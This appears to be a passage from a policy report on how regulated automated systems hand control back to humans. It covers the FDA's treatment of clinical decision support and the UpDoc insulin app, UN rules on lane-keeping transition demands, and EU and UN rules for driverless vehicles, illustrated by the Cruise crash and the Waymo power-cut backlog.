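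There may be an indirect effect, though. In an extension of the trial, participants tried to request insulin no more than three times a day, and the software automatically made up much of the shortfall. If the readings stop, those corrections stop too. People who rely on the corrections would presumably lose more insulin in the Limited state than people who request a dose at every meal. New human factors testing could have checked whether people who rely on the corrections understood this.

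### Software that only advises clinicians

US law treats much of the software that advises doctors very differently. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes some of it from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from other measuring equipment.
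2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

IDx-DR fails the first condition because it analyses photographs, and the Omnipod software fails it because it processes a sensor signal. A program that compares a patient's records with treatment guidelines and suggests drugs to a doctor could meet all four.

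The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the fourth condition. The maker should describe, in language a clinician can follow, the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the information it needs, and how its logic works. The maker should also describe the data behind the software and how well the software performed in testing. For each patient, the output should flag relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data.

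This last recommendation is the closest the guidance comes to a handover. A program that lacks a patient's kidney results could flag that they are missing and still recommend a dose. The doctor would then have to decide whether the recommendation is usable. The four conditions don't require the software to detect a case it can't handle, withhold its advice or pass the case to someone better qualified. A program could give a recommendation for every patient (100% coverage) and still qualify if the doctor could review the basis for each one.

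The condition requires only that the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not they do. If a hospital found that its doctors accepted 99% of recommendations within a few seconds, that alone wouldn't show that the software had failed the test. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because doctors already use textbooks and guidelines that don't detect their own limits, and requiring FDA review of every digital equivalent would be expensive. But it works only if the doctor has the time and knowledge to find the software's mistakes.

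The FDA's guidance does not exempt software that supports time-critical decisions from regulation as a medical device, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. Software that warns that a patient needs treatment for sepsis within minutes would therefore remain a medical device, while software that suggests options for treating long-term high blood pressure might not.

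Even then, the software isn't automatically required to defer to a clinician. It becomes subject to the FDA's ordinary device rules, and any requirement to withhold advice would have to come from the special controls for that type of device or from the review of the individual product. The guidance protects against rushed human review by regulating the software, but it doesn't set conditions for handing over to a human.

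The 2026 revision also loosens the policy on software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. A doctor who sees a single option has fewer prompts to consider alternatives, so the explanation of the basis for the recommendation matters more.

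### UpDoc: insulin advice given directly to patients

The exemption covers advice to health care professionals, so software that tells patients how much insulin to take can't use it. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, does this for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets up a treatment plan. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin doses through a phone app, by typing, chatting or speaking, and UpDoc gives instructions under the plan.

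The company markets UpDoc as using a language model to talk to patients, but the FDA's public record never mentions one. The two main documents in that record are the company's summary, published with the clearance letter (FDA (2025)), and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc. Both describe a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service", and both state that the software computes insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. It seems more likely that the model handles the conversation and fixed rules determine the dose than that the model chooses doses, but the record doesn't confirm this. The clearance is therefore not an FDA finding that a language model can safely choose insulin doses.

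Most of the detail about handovers comes from the company's summary. UpDoc can tell a patient to eat something sweet, contact their clinician or seek immediate medical attention, depending on their glucose and symptoms. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, UpDoc may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, UpDoc always locks and gives that instruction.

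The second rule handles novelty well. The software doesn't need to estimate its confidence or work out what an unfamiliar symptom means, because the trigger is the absence of a matching rule. The rule also prevents UpDoc from raising the insulin dose of someone with a new, unexplained symptom.

Other limits apply even without symptoms. By default, UpDoc can change a dose by no more than 20% at a time, but the clinician can alter this limit. It can raise a dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. Repeated reductions trigger a clinician review. Like the Omnipod fallback, these rules guard more against too much insulin than too little.

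The two documents are clearer about what triggers the handover than about who takes over. After a lock, the patient has to find medical help, and neither document explains whether UpDoc alerts the clinician at the same time, who can unlock it, or how much insulin the patient should take in the meantime. The interim dose matters because a patient who interprets "locked" as "take no insulin" could come to harm. The public record doesn't cover that dose, though the clinician's plan or the full instructions may well do so.

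The public evidence on testing is thin:

- The company did no clinical testing.
- The FDA reports that patients and clinicians took part in human factors studies, which showed that they could perform all critical tasks safely. It gives no number of participants and no results for individual tasks.
- It also reports "comprehensive testing across anticipated use scenarios" for the software, without describing the scenarios.

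Neither document reports a separate test of the lock. Such a test would need to cover the conversation software as well as the rule behind the lock. If a patient says "I've been a bit wobbly since lunch" and the software fails to record this as a symptom, the lock will not engage, however reliable the rule. The same can happen if the software records a spoken glucose reading of 115 as 150. A useful test would measure how often patients' own descriptions of symptoms led to the correct instruction, and how often harmless remarks caused an unnecessary lock. The FDA may have seen such results in the full submission, since public summaries leave a lot out.

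UpDoc reached the market through a comparison with an older product, d-Nav, which also calculates insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. The comparison supports the dosing functions but provides little evidence about the lock, because d-Nav doesn't collect symptoms. The FDA file lists the symptom reporting, the lock and the conversational interface among the key differences. The special controls for insulin pumps don't cover the lock, because UpDoc instructs a patient and doesn't command a pump.

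The clearance also includes a plan for changes that the company can make without a new submission. Every change must pass all the automated tests and keep the insulin dosing "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The permitted changes include the definitions of the symptoms that UpDoc recognises, such as those of low glucose, so the company could alter what triggers a handover without changing the dosing rules. The company's summary limits these revisions to ones that don't change the clinical decision logic, and clinical experts must review them. However, the public documents set no target for how many dangerous symptoms the revised software must catch.

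## Cars that must give the driver time to take over

The FDA leaves the timing of a handover largely to the maker of a medical device. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, specifies much of the handover process, including how often the car must check on its driver, how long it must wait for a response and how it must stop if none comes. The authority that approves the car must still judge some of the hardest parts, such as whether the car detects roadworks in time.

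### Level 3 and its operating conditions

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. The important step for handovers is from level 2 to level 3. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without relying on anyone to take over. Regulation No. 157 covers level 3 cars, whose safety depends partly on a driver who may have been doing something else.

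A level 3 car has to handle everything that could reasonably happen within its operational design domain. UNECE sets the outer limits of that domain, such as the type of road, and the manufacturer declares narrower ones, such as weather or time of day. The speed limit has changed most, rising from 60 km/h in January 2021 to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' history of the regulation. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if its sensors reach far enough ahead and it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop it makes if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

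GlobalAutoRegs lists four supplements to the January 2023 version, on matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. Its summaries mention no change to the handover times.

### What triggers a transition demand

A transition demand is the car's request that the driver take over. The regulation divides the events that call for one into planned and unplanned events. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit the driver intends to take. An unplanned event is very likely to happen at some point, but nobody knows in advance when or where. Examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching ambulance or a load falling off a lorry. The manufacturer must give the approval authority a list of the types of situation in which the car will issue a transition demand.

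The car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before a planned event. It must ask as soon as it detects an unplanned event or any fault that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

Drivers can also trigger a demand by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the seat belt, using the indicator, or pressing the brake or accelerator firmly enough. A collision triggers one too.

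If a crash is imminent and braking more gently than 5 m/s² can't prevent it, the car must brake or swerve by itself instead of handing over to the driver, and it continues driving afterwards. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay doing so until the danger has passed. When a crash is unavoidable, the car must not switch the system off or unreasonably change how it is responding. Without this rule, a manufacturer could design a car that handed over one second before impact and then argue that the driver had been in control.

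### Checking that the driver is available

The car must monitor the driver throughout the journey. The manufacturer chooses which signs show that the driver is available, which can include use of the controls, and must justify the choice with evidence. If fewer than two signs have appeared in the last 30 seconds, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

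If a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h just after showing the required signs of being available, the car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for another 15, and then wait 10 more after the transition demand before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² takes a further 9 seconds, so the car would stop about 64 seconds and 2.1 km after the driver passed out. The regulation permits this timetable, though a manufacturer can set shorter checks, and a good camera might well pick up signs of a severe medical emergency sooner.

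The availability check is easy to pass, since a driver who is absorbed in a film but blinks normally could pass it. Cutting off the built-in screens at the transition demand helps, but the regulation has no equivalent for a phone or a book.

### The ten-second window

The table shows how far a car would travel at constant speed during the minimum ten-second wait for the driver, and then while braking at 4 m/s². The last column gives the shortest forward detection range the regulation accepts for a car with that top speed.

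| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The braking distance is v²/(2 × 4), with v in metres per second. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), this is 163 m. A car travelling at that speed therefore has to issue the demand at least 524 m before a planned event such as a motorway exit, unless it slows down first.

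Unplanned events are harder to handle because the car may not detect them early enough to give the driver ten seconds to take over. At 130 km/h, a car whose sensors reach 150 m would arrive at an obstacle about four seconds after detecting it, so the car has to deal with the obstacle itself. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane at any speed at which it operates. The minimum detection range assumes braking at 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs 130 m to stop, which leaves 20 m to spare.

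The car therefore has to issue a transition demand before a hazard is immediate, while it can still drive safely for another ten seconds and then stop. If heavy rain is about to blind the sensors, a demand at the moment they fail is too late. To prevent this, the regulation requires the car to monitor its detection range and adapt, for example by slowing down. At 80 km/h, the car needs 284 m to drive for ten seconds and then stop, little more than half the distance it needs at 130 km/h.

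The car may also slow down during the ten seconds, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. If it slows from 130 km/h at a gentle 1 m/s², after ten seconds it has covered 311 m and is travelling at 94 km/h, and it needs another 85 m to stop. The total distance falls from 524 m to 396 m, and the driver still gets the full ten seconds, but following traffic has to slow down as well.

It is not entirely clear where the ten-second figure came from. The regulation includes a model of a careful driver who is already watching the road, as guidance on which collisions a car should be able to avoid. That driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 to start braking. Ten seconds is almost nine times as long, which allows for a driver who first has to look up and work out what is happening. Measured takeover times are needed to judge whether that is long enough. The regulation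 sets no maximum wait, so a manufacturer could give the driver more time if the car can keep driving safely.

The stronger warning due within four seconds must include a vibration, unless the car is already stationary. The demand ends only when the driver switches the system off by taking over or when the minimum risk manoeuvre starts, so the driver can't dismiss it with a tap, unlike an Omnipod user acknowledging an alarm. When the manoeuvre starts, the car must change the signal again to show that the situation is more urgent.

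The exception to the ten-second wait is a severe failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The failure of one sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else also makes the car unsafe. After a severe failure, the car may start to stop at once, and it may brake harder than 4 m/s². Under the regulation, such a car may fall short of the other requirements, but it must still aim to hand over safely. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat as severe. A car with a long list of them would often give its driver no time to take over.

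### What counts as taking control

A driver who touches the wheel hasn't necessarily taken over. During a transition demand, the car may switch the system off only if the driver does one of the following:

- uses the dedicated switch, with protection against accidental presses and a safeguard to ensure that the driver is controlling the steering
- steers with enough force to override the system
- brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel
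- takes hold of the wheel while the car confirms that the driver is attentive.

The car can confirm that the driver is paying attention if the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the mirrors, or is making head movements mainly directed at driving. The force needed to override the steering varies with the driver's attention, so a sleeping driver who bumps the wheel is less likely to switch the system off.

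If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows, but the system stays on and issues a transition demand so that the car isn't left with nobody steering. UNECE also prohibits the car from switching automatically to a driver assistance system after the handover. Otherwise, a driver who thought the car was still steering could let go of the wheel in a mode that requires constant supervision. The car may fade out its steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays on.

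These checks show that a driver has hands on the controls and is looking in roughly the right direction, but they can't show whether the driver has understood the traffic. A handover is valid even if the driver looks up, grabs the wheel and only notices a motorcycle a second later.

### Where the car stops

A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. If the car can change lanes, the regulation therefore requires it to aim for the place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances, such as a hard shoulder. If it can't, it stops in its own lane. Cars with a top speed of 60 km/h or less don't need to be able to change lanes, and even a car with that ability may not find a safe gap.

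During the manoeuvre, the car normally has to wait three seconds before it begins to change lanes. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h will have slowed to 87 km/h by then. The car must use its indicators during the lane change and its hazard lights the rest of the time. It may accept a slightly tighter gap than it would when overtaking. Unless local traffic rules are more specific, it should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² in an ordinary lane change. This is a reasonable compromise, since the car might otherwise have to stop in front of the same vehicle.

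The driver can take over at any point until the car stops. After that, the system switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it without restarting the car.

### What approval authorities test

Approval depends on an audit, track tests and a road test, and the audit is the part most like a medical device review. The manufacturer explains how the car behaves at the edges of its operational design domain, analyses what could go wrong, and describes how it has checked its solutions. It must show that the car is no riskier than manually driven vehicles, overall and in each type of safety-relevant scenario. The regulation sets no numerical target for this. The authority spot-checks hazards and inspects confidential material at the manufacturer's premises.

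The pass or fail criteria for track tests come directly from the regulation's technical requirements and apply to any combination of speed, road curvature and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed the car to work. Most of the detailed scenarios test driving, for example whether the car avoids a stationary motorcycle or responds safely when another car cuts in. A separate checklist covers the handover: planned and unplanned demands, an absent or unbuckled driver, a fault, the escalating warnings, and the stop. Testers may also artificially bring the car to the limits of its operating conditions.

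As in the road test, several of the events most relevant to handovers are optional. Authorities assess how the car handles faded lane markings, emergency vehicles or a police officer directing traffic only if they consider it justified, and they may accept a simulation or documents instead of a physical test.

Some of the requirements in the checklist are precise, but others need judgement.

| Part of the handover | Clear pass or fail | Judgement |
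|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The car would stop before a planned event | Has the manufacturer identified the right unplanned events? |
| Receiver | Two signs of availability within 30 seconds | Do those signs show that the driver can take over? |
| Notice | A stronger warning within 4 seconds | Are the sounds "loud and clear"? |
| Time | No minimum risk manoeuvre before 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | Is there enough time for a safe takeover? |
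| Taking control | Protection against accidental deactivation | How much steering force should override the system? |
| Fallback | A standstill, with the system off and hazard lights on | Did the car choose the safest place it could reach? |

The 4 m/s² braking limit is less strict than it looks, because the car only has to aim to stay within it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, explains that it uses "shall aim to" for requirements a system should generally meet but that circumstances may sometimes prevent it from meeting. If the phrase means the same in Regulation No. 157, one stop at 4.3 m/s² on a steep hill wouldn't necessarily be a failure.

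The checklist doesn't require a test in which a group of ordinary drivers must respond to a takeover demand they don't expect. The regulation mentions testing with real end users as one way for a manufacturer to validate its safety case, but it sets no minimum number of participants or success rate. A professional test driver who expects the demand can show that the warning comes on time and that the controls work, but this provides little evidence about how someone who has been answering emails for 40 minutes would respond.

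The road test uses a fault-free car in ordinary traffic. It must include either at least five hours of operation in heavy congestion, plus ten in free-flowing traffic if the car's operating conditions include it, or at least 16 hours in total. The authority must also complete all the mandatory scenarios and choose routes on which the car approaches the limits of its operational design domain. If roadworks or another recommended event doesn't come up within 16 hours, the manufacturer can supply results from its own tests.

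That is enough time to find a car that drives badly, but not to measure how often it misses an event that calls for a handover. If a car detected all 20 such events in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because a car with that miss rate would detect 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Estimating a miss rate of one in a thousand would take thousands of events. Simulation and the manufacturer's own driving data have to supply the rest of the evidence, so the audit probably matters more than the road test in judging whether the car detects these events reliably.

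Road tests must record at least 13 items, including speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles. None of these items is a transition demand or the driver's response to one, although the authority can ask for more data.

Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient judgement in one country can also affect roads in another. In September 2026, the working party for automated vehicles backed a proposal that would partially address this problem. At least 30 days before approving a system, an authority would have to consult the other countries where the system could operate, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those countries could then comment on how the authority had interpreted the regulation. The vote is due in March 2027.

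### What the car records

Every approved car has a recorder that logs interactions between the system and the driver. If the recorder isn't working, the driver can't activate automated lane keeping. The recorder must log each transition demand and the reason for it, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system fault or an unavailable driver. It also logs minimum risk manoeuvres, emergency manoeuvres, severe failures, detected collisions and each time the driver switches the system off. Every entry includes the date, the time and the software version.

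After a crash, an investigator could use these entries to establish whether the car had asked the driver to take over, and roughly how long before impact. The times are accurate only to within one second, so the log can't always show whether a car waited 9.5 seconds or 10.5. The reasons for switching off that the log must record also leave out one of the most natural responses to a demand to take over, an attentive driver taking hold of the wheel. Manufacturers may record that separately, but they don't have to.

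The log would also be useful for measuring how often handovers fail across many cars. If 100,000 transition demands led to 400 minimum risk manoeuvres, excluding those caused by severe failures, a regulator could ask why drivers had failed to respond 0.4% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones, such as collisions, but it does not require them to report this rate. This is a missed opportunity, since the cars already collect most of the data.

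The log would be less useful for detecting under-deferral. A car that fails to detect roadworks issues no takeover demand, so the log may not show the error unless a collision or another logged event follows.

### Driver assistance under Regulation No. 171

Regulation No. 171 has applied since 22 September 2024 and covers level 2 systems, which can steer, brake and start manoeuvres. The driver stays responsible, so the system mainly monitors whether the driver is paying attention. A level 3 car must also monitor for situations it can't handle.

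A level 2 car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, by checking for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car gives distinct warnings, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it brings itself to a complete stop. From outside, this can look much like a missed level 3 handover, but only a level 3 driver may watch a film until the car signals them to take over. Doing so in a level 2 car is misuse of the system.

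In its regulation, UNECE acknowledges that a level 2 system may fail to recognise some conditions it can't handle. The driver has to notice these, even after an hour in which the system has driven perfectly. UNECE also warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it improves, because they come to trust it. The system can detect when drivers look away, but it can't directly detect when they are looking at the road and thinking about something else. A better level 2 system could therefore fail less often but leave the driver less prepared for each failure, and whether it is safer overall depends on which effect is larger.

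### Few new cars to hand over

Carmakers in Europe have been moving from level 3 back to level 2. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021. A report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), says the option cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and was useful mainly in motorway traffic jams, in clear daytime weather and on roads with detailed maps. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and has also dropped it from the revised EQS. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company would concentrate on advanced level 2 systems and then go straight to level 4, which Burzer expects in mass-produced cars only after 2030.

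BMW also isn't offering its level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, although it is continuing development, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its level 3 system was ready, but shelved it before any sales, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The same report cites an analysis by the data company Mobility Global, which blames high costs, narrow operating conditions and infrequent use. A level 3 manufacturer also takes on more legal risk and has to test many more unusual situations, because the car is responsible while it drives.

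Weak demand and high prices could explain these decisions without any safety problem, so the decisions don't show that the ten-second handover failed. They also don't affect the approvals of cars already on the road. Still, the incentives are awkward, because Mercedes's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, works in many more places than Drive Pilot did, but the requirement that it detect situations it can't handle is much weaker, since the driver is supposed to be watching. It can drive from start to destination, including on city streets, with the driver supervising. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, calls it a "Level 2++" system, a label that isn't part of the SAE scale.

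A manufacturer that returns to level 3 may not have to meet Regulation No. 157. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a broader regulation on automated driving, No. 185, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026. Officials expect it to come into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. A supplement put forward for a vote at the same meeting would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they already had approval under No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

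## Driverless vehicles that must stop safely or call for help

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to answer a transition demand. Instead, the vehicle can bring itself to a stable stop, which EU law calls a minimal risk condition, and remote staff can answer questions that the software can't settle, such as whether to drive around a lorry blocking the lane. The staff give guidance but usually don't drive the vehicle, so it has to stay safe while it waits for them.

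*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. These markets are still small. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the approval scheme has allowed no more than 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. The Commission is lifting that limit for self-parking cars first.

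### Stopping without a driver

The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the vehicle can operate, including rain, fog, light and road markings. The vehicle must recognise those conditions and anticipate when it is about to leave them. When it reaches their limit, or when any failure prevents it from driving, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn the remote operator if there is one. Unlike a lane-keeping car, it does not wait ten seconds first, because it has no driver.

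Some of these vehicles also have a driver's seat and a manual mode. The EU rules let them switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, which avoids handing a moving vehicle to someone who isn't ready.

As in Regulation No. 157, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, it would stop from 50 km/h in about 24 metres. A shuttle bus with standing passengers normally has to stay within 2.4 m/s², except in an emergency. This lengthens the stop to 40 metres.

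Where the vehicle should stop is harder to specify. The regulation requires "the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. A vehicle with a failing sensor might have to choose between stopping at once in a live lane and driving another 200 metres to a lay-by, and the regulation has no formula for comparing the two. Approval tests must also confirm that the vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic, for example by blocking a lane with too many of these stops, but the regulation sets no limit on their number.

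The vehicle may move off again once its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. A manufacturer can therefore design a vehicle that restarts without human involvement.

The 2026 amendment adds an exception for self-parking cars. If a brief positioning error makes a car appear to have left its permitted area, and the car then confirms that it is still inside, it can continue without a minimal risk stop. This reduces unnecessary stops without weakening the boundary.

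### What remote staff may do

The European Commission calls the remote helper a "remote intervention operator". This person may switch the automated system on or off, tell the vehicle to stop, change its route and help passengers, but may never drive the vehicle. They may confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed only while it is stationary. After a minimal risk stop, they may ask the vehicle to move itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

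BSI (2023), Britain's standards body, similarly excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from "remote assistance", so a remote assistant in this sense can't rescue a vehicle that is about to crash. DGITM (2024), a French government transport directorate, says French rules also separate the operator, who carries out interventions, from a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures.

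If a vehicle has a remote operator, it must have cameras showing its interior and surroundings, a way for passengers to call the operator, and doors that the operator can open. It must log each request to the operator, each input from the operator and each minimal risk manoeuvre, with times accurate to within one second.

The manufacturer must also give the approval authority a list of the types of situation that lead to a request for support, and the procedure for a failed request. The authority must check how the vehicle handles critical scenarios, and the regulation gives a lost connection and an absent operator as examples. In one respect, this tests the receiver better than the test for lane-keeping cars does, because it includes failure of the remote link. But it tests one vehicle at a time, so it doesn't cover an operator who is present but has 50 other vehicles waiting.

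### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to roughly 11 km/h.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane can be sensible after a minor side impact. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so they would stay stopped after a crash like this one.

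The fallback itself caused further injury here. The car detected that something had gone wrong but misjudged what had happened, and it responded with a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. It did not ignore a human's instructions.

It is unclear whether the EU regulation would have prevented this. After a crash, it requires a vehicle to aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. If Cruise's first stop counted as that condition, the car would not have been allowed to move again until its own checks or an operator had confirmed that the cause of the stop was gone. If the first stop was only part of the manoeuvre to reach that condition, the car could have continued towards "the safest possible place". The regulation doesn't clearly say which reading is right, and it doesn't explicitly require a vehicle to locate an injured person before it moves.

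A human check might have helped, but only if it came before the car began to pull over. The closest EU equivalent to what Cruise's car did is the 6 km/h repositioning manoeuvre, which starts with an operator's request, whereas Cruise's software started the pull-over by itself. Even the EU rules let the manufacturer rely on the vehicle's self-checks instead of an operator when the vehicle resumes normal driving, and those checks would add little protection if they repeated the original error.

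Ordinary road testing would be unlikely to reveal the fault. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a 100,000-mile test would have about a 1% chance of including one, so a regulator would have to stage the situation to test for it.

The EU's minimum list of tests for driverless vehicles includes pedestrians who stand in, cross or walk along the lane, but not pedestrians trapped against or under the vehicle after an impact. The rules for self-parking cars include a more relevant test, in which a stationary car must not set off when testers place an object around it. The object represents the smallest road user the car can detect. A version with a dummy partly under the vehicle after a simulated collision would be a reasonable addition to the driverless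 tests. Authorities can already request extra scenarios, so they could use this one without waiting for an amendment.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Driverless taxis operated by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, did not get enough human help. They stopped in the streets and added to the congestion.

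A few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited too long for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced the requests out of caution when its service was smaller. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

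Each request may have been reasonable on its own, but one event triggered them across the fleet while the number of people available to answer stayed much the same. Suppose, for example, that 500 cars share four remote operators and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Together, the operators can handle eight requests a minute.

| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time before a car needs help | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
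| Requests per minute if nobody has to queue | About 4 | About 48 |
| Operators needed to keep up | About 2 | About 24 |
| Average time stopped per request, with four operators | Usually little more than 30 seconds | About 52 minutes |
| Cars stopped at any moment | About 2 | About 420 |

The last two figures for the power cut apply once the queue has settled. With 500 cars and eight answers a minute, each car gets an answer every 62.5 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and is stationary for the rest. In practice, a company would suspend the service long before then, as Waymo did.

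Under the EU's definition, an operator can confirm a proposed manoeuvre only when the vehicle is at a standstill, so a vehicle waiting in a traffic lane obstructs traffic until the operator responds. A longer queue for help therefore makes each request more disruptive. Under Chow's rule, if an error is assigned a loss of 20, raising the loss for a deferral from 1 to 5 lowers the confidence threshold for acting without help from 95% to 75%.

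Letting cars take more chances because the control room is busy would be uncomfortable. Waymo could instead hire more staff, make the cars better at handling dark traffic signals, or withdraw cars before the queue grows. Its software change is meant to improve how the cars handle dark signals, which seems sensible for a situation the company has now seen thousands of times. The change may not help with the next unfamiliar event that affects the whole fleet.

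### The UN's global rules

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will count as legally adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

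A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries that belong to a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. It doesn't automatically become national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start its own process to incorporate all or part of it.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's guide, describes how the UN rules distinguish between automated driving features that need a person ready to take over and features that don't. Both must be able to reach what the UN calls a "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to clarify the rules, says that a feature that leaves its operating conditions, with or without a standby driver, must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic law.

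The UN text specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or exactly where. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or finding the nearest parking space. This flexibility is understandable, since a car with failed steering can't search for a parking space, but it leaves a lot to the manufacturer's judgement.

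Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, their safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. This approach can cover far more situations than a track test, but it depends on what manufacturers look for and report. Cruise, for example, later admitted giving the US government a false report that left out the dragging.

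The UN rules also leave a gap in what manufacturers must report. Manufacturers must report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. However, SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the reporting annex doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition but stops somewhere unsafe, or when conflicts occur on the way. An injury like the one in the Cruise crash would presumably be reportable as a collision, but a pull-over that narrowly missed a cyclist might not be, even though it would be a useful warning of the same sort of fault.

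### No limit on waiting time

The EU regulation's performance requirements set no maximum time for answering a vehicle's request for help, no minimum number of operators per vehicle and no cap on simultaneous requests. The manufacturer must have a procedure for failed requests but can decide when a request has failed.

The UN regulation seems unlikely to fill this gap. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text uses "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, which means disabling the automated system from a distance. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean support for decisions such as lane choice while the vehicle keeps performing the whole driving task. The guidance describes this as a developing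 area. In October 2026, the UK suggested possible new requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US regulator may add a chapter on remote assistance to its guidance, but that guidance is voluntary, and comments are open until July 2027.

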